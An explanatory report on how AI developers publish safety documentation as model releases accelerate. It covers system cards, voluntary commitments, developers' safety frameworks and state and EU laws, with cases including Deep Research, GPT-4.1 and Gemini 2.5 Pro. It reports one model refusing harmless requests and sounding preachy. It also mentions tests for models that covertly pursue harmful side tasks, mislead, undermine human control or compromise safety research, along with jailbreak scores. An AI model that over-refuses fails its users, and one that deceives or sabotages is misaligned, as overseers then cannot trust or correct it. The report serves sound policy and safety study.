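# How AI developers document safety when models ship faster than full system cards can be written

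## What developers promised to publish, and how fast they now release models

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases an AI model, it usually publishes a safety document that lists the tests it ran, their results, the protections it added and, in fuller versions, its reasons for thinking the model fit for release. Most of these documents are called model cards or system cards. In 2023 and 2024, the leading developers promised governments that they would report publicly on their models. Since then, the interval between releases has shrunk to a few weeks, and developers have turned to lighter formats: one card for several models, addenda to earlier cards, short cards with a longer report to follow, web dashboards, and risk reports on a fixed schedule. Whether these formats meet the promises in substance depends on what the developers promised and what a full report contains.

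### Model cards and system cards

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They wanted every released machine-learning model to come with a record of one or two pages. They objected that people who relied on such models in hiring, policing or medicine could not learn beforehand where the models failed. For instance, commercial face-recognition systems were already in use when people discovered that they made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

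"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The quantitative analyses should break results down by group. In one of the paper's examples, a smile detector was wrong much more often when it classed older men as smiling than when it classed other people as smiling, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

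Mitchell and colleagues' other example is a classifier of toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. A card for one version would mislead a user of the other, so they wanted developers to update the card with each new release. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards strictly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as well.

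A commercial chatbot combines a model with filters, standing instructions, connections to other software, and staff or programs that watch for misuse. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine and the whole system to the car. It credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the finished product and not in the model alone. According to the paper, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google prefers model cards with separate safety documents, and Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. It adds that many of Meta's own system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts.

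For large general-purpose models, the terms roughly mean the following. A model card is a short structured document on one model's purpose, limits, test results and safety performance. A system card is a longer report on a model as deployed, covering its safety tests, safeguards and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Some developers also write a technical report, a paper-length account of a model or model family that may include safety results.

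The summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) give a fair picture of what a full system card contains. One part covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Other parts cover whether the model refuses harmful requests but not legitimate ones, whether it resists instructions that attackers hide in web pages or emails, whether it is honest and politically unbiased, and whether it secretly pursues harmful side tasks. A separate section covers ordinary skill benchmarks.

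Anthropic treated Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model from October 2026, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make known chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with automated filters against requests for such help.

System cards have grown much longer. In his blog post *System Card*, Willison counted 120 pages in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, nearly three times the length of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. Bike4Mind's reference page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, lists the card for those two models at 319 pages.

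### Three voluntary promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth of its eight commitments the companies undertake to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include

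1. the safety evaluations, with those of dangerous capabilities as far as the company can responsibly disclose them;
2. significant limits in performance that bear on appropriate use;
3. a discussion of societal risks such as unfairness and bias;
4. the results of adversarial testing for fitness for deployment.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the model do what it should not. Under the first commitment, the companies use independent experts in red-teaming all major releases within scope, and disclose their procedures in the same reports.

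The promise to publish reports covers only models "within scope". Ee and O'Brien pointed out at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the commitments explicitly target frontier models. They apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Three years on, it is unclear what "current" means. If it means July 2023, nearly every general-purpose model that the leading developers now release is within scope. If it means the day of release, developers owe a report only when a model surpasses everything already on the market, and never for a small, cheap or merely competitive model. The list of 2023 models favours the fixed date but does not settle the question.

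Some developers have gone further than the narrow reading requires. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, although it judged neither model more capable overall than others it already had.

On 30 October 2023, the G7 governments agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, under which developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems. The suggested contents closely follow the White House list, with risks to human rights added. A model need not surpass the frontier to be covered, and developers should keep the reports up to date, a provision absent from the White House text. The code also recommends testing at several points in a system's life, not just before launch. However,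 its wording is softer, since the listed contents are examples, the whole code is voluntary guidance, and developers are to apply it in proportion to risk.

The questionnaire for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* provides a modest check on compliance, because companies state in it whether they publish such reports and how often they update them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to file, in April 2025, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide to the code and its follow-up.

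The third promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government announced the commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

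The signatories' main commitment is a safety framework. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also includes a general commitment to report capabilities, limitations and proper uses. The companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage risk, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to explain what part outsiders play in their risk assessments. They do not promise a report for each release. The Seoul text is wider in scope than the narrow reading of the White House one, because it defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced, which includes models that only equal their rivals.

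The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, but none of the three texts sets a deadline for reports on individual models. Under their literal wording, a company could publish its report a month after releasing the model and still keep its promise. The missing deadline soon mattered when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, cited all three promises in criticizing the release. The texts also set no penalty. Anthropic itself argued for legislation in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, partly because companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures. Companies now also have some legal duties, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page separates its compliance document for California's SB 53 and other rules from its voluntary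 policy.

### The pace of releases

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published early in 2025, lists the six system cards the company had released since signing the White House commitments about a year and a half earlier: DALL·E 3, GPT-4's vision features, GPT-4o, o1, Sora and Operator.

The corresponding page on 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, looks quite different. Its eight newest documents all date from October and November. One covers an image classifier, three are system cards for newly released products or versions, and four update earlier cards. Three of those updates are addenda for GPT-Rosalind-6, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, and the fourth is a joint October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna had two updates within a single month. Although GPT-6.1 Terra has its own name, OpenAI documented it in an addendum to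 the GPT-6 Astra card.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives a longer run of dates. It lists 19 cards for the Gemini family dated from 18 November 2025 to 5 November 2026, about one every 19 days. Ten of them are dated 21 July 2026 or later, which would put the recent interval nearer to 11 or 12 days. With cards for music, video, robotics and open models included, the total for the same period is 30.

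These figures are approximate, because the index shows when Google last updated a card, not when it first published it. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in late March 2025, is dated 27 June 2025. Revisions may therefore explain some of the apparent crowding in recent months. But a single entry can also cover several models, as "Gemini 3.8 Audio" does for four. The releases also differ in weight, and seven of the 19 cards are for image or audio models. Even with generous allowance for all this, Google publishes or revises a Gemini card about once a month.

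Anthropic releases fewer models and writes more about each. In about four months of 2026, it published six system cards covering seven models. The cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 are dated 30 June and 24 July. Anthropic published a joint card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and separate cards for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 followed by October.

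### Why a full card takes long

The test runs are the most visible part of the work. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Its test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of requests. The company runs each pair with and without the standing instructions of its own chat product, which gives 5,400 answers to grade. For Haiku 5.5, an automated attacker made 10,800 attempts, 200 in each of 54 scenarios. Machines can do most of this in parallel, so volume alone would not hold up a release for long. But people have to design the tests, look into odd results and decide whether the automated graders were right.

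Tests that need human experts are slower still. To learn whether a model helps a novice with dangerous biology, a developer may have to recruit participants, give them time with the model and then have specialists judge what they produced. Anthropic skipped this step for Haiku 5.5 and ran only automated biology tests, on the ground that the model was not at the frontier. That is reasonable if the model was in fact behind the frontier. It also suggests that tests needing human experts are the most likely to be dropped when a company has many models to release.

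Outside testing adds a delay that the developer does not fully control. In its 2025 account, OpenAI names METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, as partners in its assessments, and reports that the US and UK AI safety institutes evaluated o1-preview and o1. Such groups need access to something close to the final model, because further training can change the behaviour they measured. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, reports that the UK institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and that Anthropic included this finding in the card. A developer that receives an unwelcome result like this shortly before launch has to investigate it, explain it or postpone the release.

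The next step is review. Under the procedure OpenAI described in 2025, a Safety Advisory Group examines the risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee can delay a major release until it is satisfied. The reviewers cannot finish until the results are in, and the system card cannot give the reasons for release until the reviewers have finished. It is harder to establish how many weeks this takes than how much work it involves. Still, several of the steps must happen in sequence, and all of them compete for the same experts when the next model is two or three weeks behind.

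A developer can save time with carried-over evidence, meaning a test result or argument about one model that is used to support a claim about another. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached its higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy because Opus 5.5, which was more capable on most tests, had not reached them. This inference depends on how the models rank, and the ranking may not hold on every test. Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic places well below Mythos 5.1 in biology overall, did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test with RNA sequences. For some risks, the ranking hardly helps. Anthropic notes that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer did not intend, and it tested Haiku 5.5 for this separately.

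### Five questions to ask of a format

Five questions are a better test than length of whether a lighter format keeps the substance of the promises. Two pages may be enough for a minor update, while a three-hundred-page card may still omit a result that matters.

1. Is every significant release covered? The White House commitments and the G7 code both use the word "significant" and neither defines it, so a developer can reduce its obligations by classing a release as minor, as a preview or as a mere update.

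2. Is the document out at release? A card is of most use to someone who is deciding whether to adopt the model, and its value to outside critics also falls once the model has millions of users. Developers and critics may disagree about what counts as the release. OpenAI undertook in early 2025 to publish a system card for its deep research product before it expanded access, while Nolan and Kahn counted the card as late because it appeared weeks after the first launch.

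3. Does it contain what the developer promised? The four items on the White House list are the natural standard. A document that gives benchmark scores and a sentence about responsible development leaves out most of them.

4. Does it rest on tests of that model? Carried-over evidence is legitimate where the developer identifies it and explains why it transfers. Where a card leaves the origin of a result unclear, the reader may take a finding about an older or larger model for a finding about the one in use.

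5. Can a reader later see what the developer said at release and what it changed? In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) keeps a dated list of edits. Three of the six entries for 5 December 2025 correct typing errors or a caption, but another records a new paragraph on the company's practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Without the list, a reader who opened the card in January would have assumed that the paragraph had been there from the start.

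## How developers and laws decide whether a release needs its own report

A company releasing a new or altered model can write a full card, write an addendum to an earlier card, or publish nothing. It has to decide both whether the model needs new safety tests and whether it must publish a report. A developer may test a model thoroughly and keep the results private, or publish a card that relies mostly on evidence carried over from earlier models. The White House and G7 texts are largely about publication, while the developers' safety frameworks deal mostly with testing. Two OpenAI releases in early 2025 fell outside both.

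### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

At the start of February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for tens of minutes and then writes a long report, without publishing a system card. It was available only to subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan, who each had 100 queries a month. It ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released on its own. Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. That was about twice the previous best, although Deep Research could use a web browser and a programming tool.

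The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked OpenAI why, and published its reply in *We're in Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI said it had tested this version of o3, rated it a "Medium" risk under its safety framework, and run further tests on the risks of web browsing. It also said it would publish a card when it extended the feature to the $20 Plus plan. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out on 25 February, the same day the Plus rollout began (Willison, 2025). In the card, OpenAI says it used the interval for more human and automated testing of selected risks.

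Mowshowitz concluded from his inquiries that OpenAI saw a duty to publish only when a model reached Plus users, free users or the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. He objected that anyone with $200 could buy access, and could open several accounts to get around the query limit, so the restriction offered little protection against the worst misuse. He thought the launch went against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. He quoted Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who complained that the announcement left it unclear whether any red-teaming had taken place. Brundage saw value in releasing a product in stages but did not accept that a high price excused everything else.

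OpenAI had some good reasons to wait. Releasing first to a small group of paying users lets a developer find problems before millions of people have the product, and a card written three weeks later can include them. But OpenAI says it had a risk rating and had finished its governance review before the launch. It could have first published a page with the rating, the tests behind it and the open questions, and the full card later.

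Limited access did not justify the lack of a safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI released the model to developers through the API on 14 April 2025, and outsiders had already been using it for two weeks. Willison reported that it had been available in preview under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Under the rule Mowshowitz described, an API release called for a safety report. OpenAI published none, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

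The argument is reasonable for catastrophic risk, because OpenAI had already published a card for o1, and a model weaker than o1 in the dangerous fields should add no new danger there. But Miranda Bogen, director of the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing safety evaluations of powerful recent models.

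Events a month later support her. On 14 May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT for paying users, replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for everyone, and published safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a new web page. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) lists 0.99 on a test of refusing unsafe requests and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. On StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, the model scored only 0.23, lower than o3 or GPT-4o mini. None of these scores concerns weapons or catastrophe, but a company that had built a product on GPT-4.1 in April would have wanted to know the StrongReject result. The White House list covers more than dangerous capabilities, and on its other items a model behind the frontier can easily do worse than an older one.

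OpenAI relied on limited access for Deep Research and on limited capability for GPT-4.1. If a card is due at launch only when a model is both at the frontier and widely available, then no launch card is required for a powerful model with few users or an ordinary model with many. Under the White House text, the omission for GPT-4.1 is excusable only if "current" frontier is read narrowly, to mean the frontier on the day of release. The omission for Deep Research is harder to excuse on either reading, because the product was on sale to the public and its score was well above any earlier score.

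### When safety frameworks call for new tests

METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a common element of safety frameworks. Early frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to evaluate, mostly as multiples of "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required them after a fourfold increase or three months of fine-tuning, and a 2024 revision extended the three months to six. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

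Such numbers let anyone who knew the figures work out when a test was due. They suited a time when models improved mainly because developers trained them on more data with more chips. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so the company can release better models more often. A model might now become much more capable with far less than a doubling of compute. The frameworks have therefore moved to judgements about capability.

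OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks of that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on the protections against a severe harm and how well they work. The framework gives four examples of deployments that it covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally;
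- any system that acts on its own for its user and substantially extends the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates, and distilled models, with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is usually a smaller one that developers train on a larger model's outputs.

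Each covered model goes through a set of automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by human experts. The group also decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model.

OpenAI can discover an unexpected capability gain in an incremental update only by measuring the model, but the framework does not specify what measurements an update must undergo before OpenAI classes it as not covered. Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that the company had updated the document but criticized the new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. A footnote partly supports his criticism. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below its High threshold, the result will ordinarily need no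 additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the framework's change log, which he found incomplete.

The footnote matters less than it did, because it applies only to models derived from ones below High. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The footnote does not exempt a fine-tuned version of such a model, though the main rule may if the flagship's Safeguards Report already covers the risk.

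The framework's brief passage on publication commits OpenAI to releasing information about "major deployments", including the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also releases information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety. The passage does not define "major" or set a deadline. If "major" excludes models behind the frontier, OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 under these rules today without a system card.

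These rules may soon change. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its public release. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back. Slower releases should leave more time to write system cards, but an internal review does not replace a system card.

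Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, has a more explicit procedure for updates. Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk deployments such as a small group of trusted testers. For later versions it repeats the assessment only if both of these conditions hold:

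1. the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance;
2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

To find out, Google compares versions after each completed round of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a trained model with examples and feedback. It looks at the model's origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores. It may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds. Google may use the same check for non-frontier models, which OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1 would have excluded from the start.

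Google compares each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment. A developer that compared each version only with the one before could release ten small improvements in a row, none of them material, and end up with a much stronger model that it had never fully tested. Google's baseline prevents this, at least on paper. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its main danger levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches a dangerous level between two assessments. The condition about acceptable risk is the weak point because it depends on what Google believes, and the framework allows for "some level of subjective analysis" in all such assessments. The procedure also governs only testing. Google's practice of labelling new models "experimental" has had more influence on when the public sees the results.

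Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and moved much of the analysis into risk reports issued on a schedule. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those already covered, it must publish a discussion of how the new model affects the earlier analysis. The requirements for other models are lighter, but Anthropic has written full system cards even for models less capable than its best.

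All three companies now ask roughly whether a model has become more capable in a way that undermines an earlier conclusion. This is a better test than whether compute has doubled, because risk depends on capability, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must state basic facts such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic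 risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The Act accepts a system card or model card that contains the required information, so developers need not write a separate document. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The subscription price makes no difference, so launching Deep Research to $200 customers today would require a report on launch day if the underlying model was over the compute threshold. A preview such as Quasar is less clear, since a company could describe it as an evaluation. Whether a model like GPT-4.1 would need a report depends on its training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

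The Act does not define "substantially modified", so companies have to interpret it themselves. The phrase might refer to the amount of extra training, a rise in capability, new tools, or weaker safeguards, and an update could be substantial in one respect and trivial in the others. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules and serves as its official safety framework under the Californian Act. The framework equates the Act's transparency reports with the model reports the EU expects, and adds that OpenAI publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting" at launch. It gives no test for when a modification is substantial, and its rules on updating a report apply only to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

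The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that requires a Safety and Security Model Report on each model with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one first. One report may cover several models if the Office could not understand the assessment of one without the others. The public sees a summary at most, and only where publishing it would help assess or reduce the risk.

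The code is much more specific than SB 53 about updates. OpenAI says that under the code it will update a model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. When a deliberate change to the model prompts an update, the code requires the developer to finish the new assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model to check whether the report needs revision.

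For its most capable models, OpenAI will in any case decide every six months whether an update is necessary. It will not consider one necessary if

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the code, which compares it with a model that has already had a full assessment.

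The exemption for a model about to be overtaken made sense when a flagship lasted a year, because a new report on a product that is about to become obsolete has little value. But when releases come every few weeks, a developer often plans to release a stronger model the next month, and the older model may stay on sale and in heavy use long after its successor arrives. In the code, these exemptions apply only to the six-monthly duty. OpenAI's sentence is worded less carefully and could be read as also excusing an update after a deliberate change.

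New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. The state amended it before it took effect, bringing it close to California's law, so developers will probably prepare one document for both. Under both laws, developers will be unsure what makes a modification substantial, and the two states' authorities might decide this differently.

New York has not yet been able to enforce its law, and the European Commission had no power to fine providers of general-purpose models before August 2026. California has had the most time to enforce its law. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 cites no decision or official guidance from any of the three on when a changed model needs a new report. Until one of them rules on a disputed release, developers' lawyers will decide which changed models need one.

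### A coding model six weeks after its flagship

Suppose a large developer releases a flagship model with a full system card. The flagship took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the developer treats it as dangerous enough in cybersecurity to need special safeguards. Six weeks later, the developer releases a version fine-tuned for programming. The new model has its own name, runs behind the same filters, and is clearly better at long software tasks. The table gives the likely result under each rule, with each company's framework applied as if the developer had adopted it.

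| Rule | What decides the matter | Likely result for the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Whether the release is "significant" and the model beyond the "current" frontier | A public report if "current" means July 2023. Otherwise it depends on whether the model is more powerful overall than its rivals |
| Early numerical triggers | Growth in effective compute, or months of fine-tuning | No new tests |
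| OpenAI, 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that the flagship's Safeguards Report does not address | New tests only if the model might reach a higher cyber threshold or the old safeguards no longer fit. A public report if the release is "major" |
| Google, 2026 | A material gain that could undermine the earlier case for acceptable risk | A quick comparison with the flagship. A full assessment only if the gain affects that case |
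| Anthropic, 2026 | Whether the model is significantly more capable than those already covered | A system card, going by its recent practice. New risk analysis only for a significant advance |
| California's SB 53 | Whether the model is new or "substantially modified" | A public report at release if it is either. The Act does not settle whether it is |
| EU code of practice | Whether the change undermines the basis for accepting the risk | An updated report to the AI Office before release if it does. The public may see nothing |
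| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Probably the same as in California |

The older numerical thresholds work worst in this case. Six weeks of fine-tuning is less than the three months that Anthropic and Google once allowed, and it would hardly double a flagship model's compute. Yet programming is the skill most closely related to finding and exploiting software flaws, so this kind of update ought to get new cyber tests. The newer rules can cover it because they are based on what the model can do. The developer will find it awkward to advertise a large advance in programming while maintaining that the model's capabilities have not materially changed.

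How much new documentation the release needs depends largely on how close the flagship was to the next threshold. If it was far below, a modest gain in programming changes nothing important. An addendum that reports new cyber results and refers to the flagship's card for the rest would be proportionate, similar in form to OpenAI's addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. If the flagship was just below the threshold, the same gain could push the new model over it, and the old evidence about cyber risk would be of little use. In both cases, the biology results might still apply if someone has checked that fine-tuning did not weaken the model's refusals.

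In California, the company's safest course is to publish a report at launch, because it is hard to sell a model under its own name as a clear improvement and then deny that it is new or substantially modified. An addendum would probably be enough if it contains the required summaries or clearly shows where to find them, though the Act does not specify whether the report can be split across two documents.

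If the company decides that no rule applies and publishes nothing, its customers cannot tell whether it compared the new model with the flagship and found no added danger, or never compared them. A short public notice would remove the doubt if it named the baseline model, the tests the company ran, and its reason for not writing a new report.

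## Google's short cards and later reports since Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental" and without a model card. It published no safety information about the model until 22 days later, when it released a seven-page card on 16 April. A 17-page version followed by 9 May, and a technical report on the whole model family in June. Google made two promises about future reports in the April card, and by May it had deleted one of them. Its later reporting has been better but uneven. New flagship generations have come with long safety reports, while many models in between have had only short cards.

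### The "experimental" label

In a 2 April statement to *Fortune*, where Nolan and Kahn accused it of breaking its promises, Google said that it had tested the model before release and that more documents would follow. It argued that full documentation is due at general availability, the stage at which it calls a model finished, and that an experimental release comes earlier. Once the card was out, Google called the accusation of broken promises "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*.

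Developers can have good reasons to let people try an unfinished model, but anyone could use this one, and Google was already advertising its lead on common benchmarks. Google also used the label inconsistently, calling the model a "Preview" in the title of the April card and "Experimental" in the card's benchmark table.

If a developer waits until general availability to publish a model card, a model that never reaches that stage may never have one. This seems to have happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind lists no card for it in its index and notes at the foot of the page that it released the model only as an experimental model.

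The dispute outlasted the first card. In late August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to

1. define "deployment" as the point at which the public can use a model;
2. publish safety evaluation reports on a set timetable for all future releases;
3. name the government bodies and independent groups that test each model, and give the dates of the tests.

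Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It had a fair case on lateness, because none of the three promises to governments sets a deadline. Its case on outside testing was weaker, because the Seoul signatories promised to explain what part outsiders play in their risk assessments, and Google's April card contains nothing about this.

### The April card

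Most of the numbers in the first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) measure the model's capabilities. A full-page table compares it with five rivals on mathematics, programming, image understanding and other subjects. The safety results are five numbers from automated tests, each measuring the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to text prompts broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often.

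Google does not give the underlying rates, so a fall of 3.6 points could take violations from 4% to an excellent 0.4% or from 40% to an alarming 36.4%. Because of the baseline Google chose, a customer using Gemini 2.0 also cannot tell whether the new model is safer than the one it would replace.

The card does poorly against the White House list. It mentions dangerous-capability tests in one line, as a type of evaluation that Google carries out, but gives no results. Google reports that specialist teams tried to make the model misbehave, but it leaves their findings out of the table. The card also gives no results on bias. It does better on performance limits, since Google admits that the model refuses some harmless requests and can sound "preachy". The card also mentions evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team". They appear to be Google's own staff, though they could be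 mistaken for independent experts.

Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called the card meagre. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a fuller report only "once per model family". *Fortune* reported that he feared Google would stop releasing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for programming or cybersecurity, although these can behave very differently from the original model. Google has since written separate cards for at least some special versions, including Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This partly addresses his concern, though a separate card is useful only to the extent that it includes new tests.

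### The deleted promise

In the introduction to the April card, Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next one to come after the 2.5 series reached general availability. It also promised reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, repeats the promise of a technical report word for word. Google replaced the promise of regular dangerous-capability reports with a statement that model cards "may be updated from time-to-time", for example with new evaluations when it improves a model.

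| | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 pages | 17 pages |
| Versions covered | March version | March version and May update |
| Technical report | Once per model family | Unchanged |
| Further reports on dangerous capabilities | "At regular cadences", one "coming soon" | No promise. Cards "may be updated" |
| Dangerous-capability results | None | Results in four risk areas |
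| Outside testers | No mention | A mention, without names or results |
| Fall in violations on text prompts, March version | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Fall in violations on image prompts, March version | 4.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain in following instructions safely, March version | 12.6 points | 4.3 points |

The report that was "coming soon" in April had probably appeared by then as a new section of the card itself, which would explain part of the deletion. It would not explain why Google also removed "regular cadences". Outsiders can hold a company to a regular schedule, but not to a statement that it may update a card. Google explained some much smaller changes in footnotes, including a new order for the rows of one table, but did not record this one.

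The last three rows of the table all describe the March 2025 version of the model. Google had since improved its tests and warned that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards. It ran the new tests on both the March version and the May update, so readers can compare the two. But anyone who relied on the image-prompt figure in April would have had to reconsider within a month, because most of the apparent improvement was absent from the new results.

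### Results added by May

The longer card includes the evidence that critics had most wanted. Google tested the model in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; and "deceptive alignment", by which it means a model's ability to undermine human control. Google's safety framework sets one or more "critical capability levels" for each area, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of these levels.

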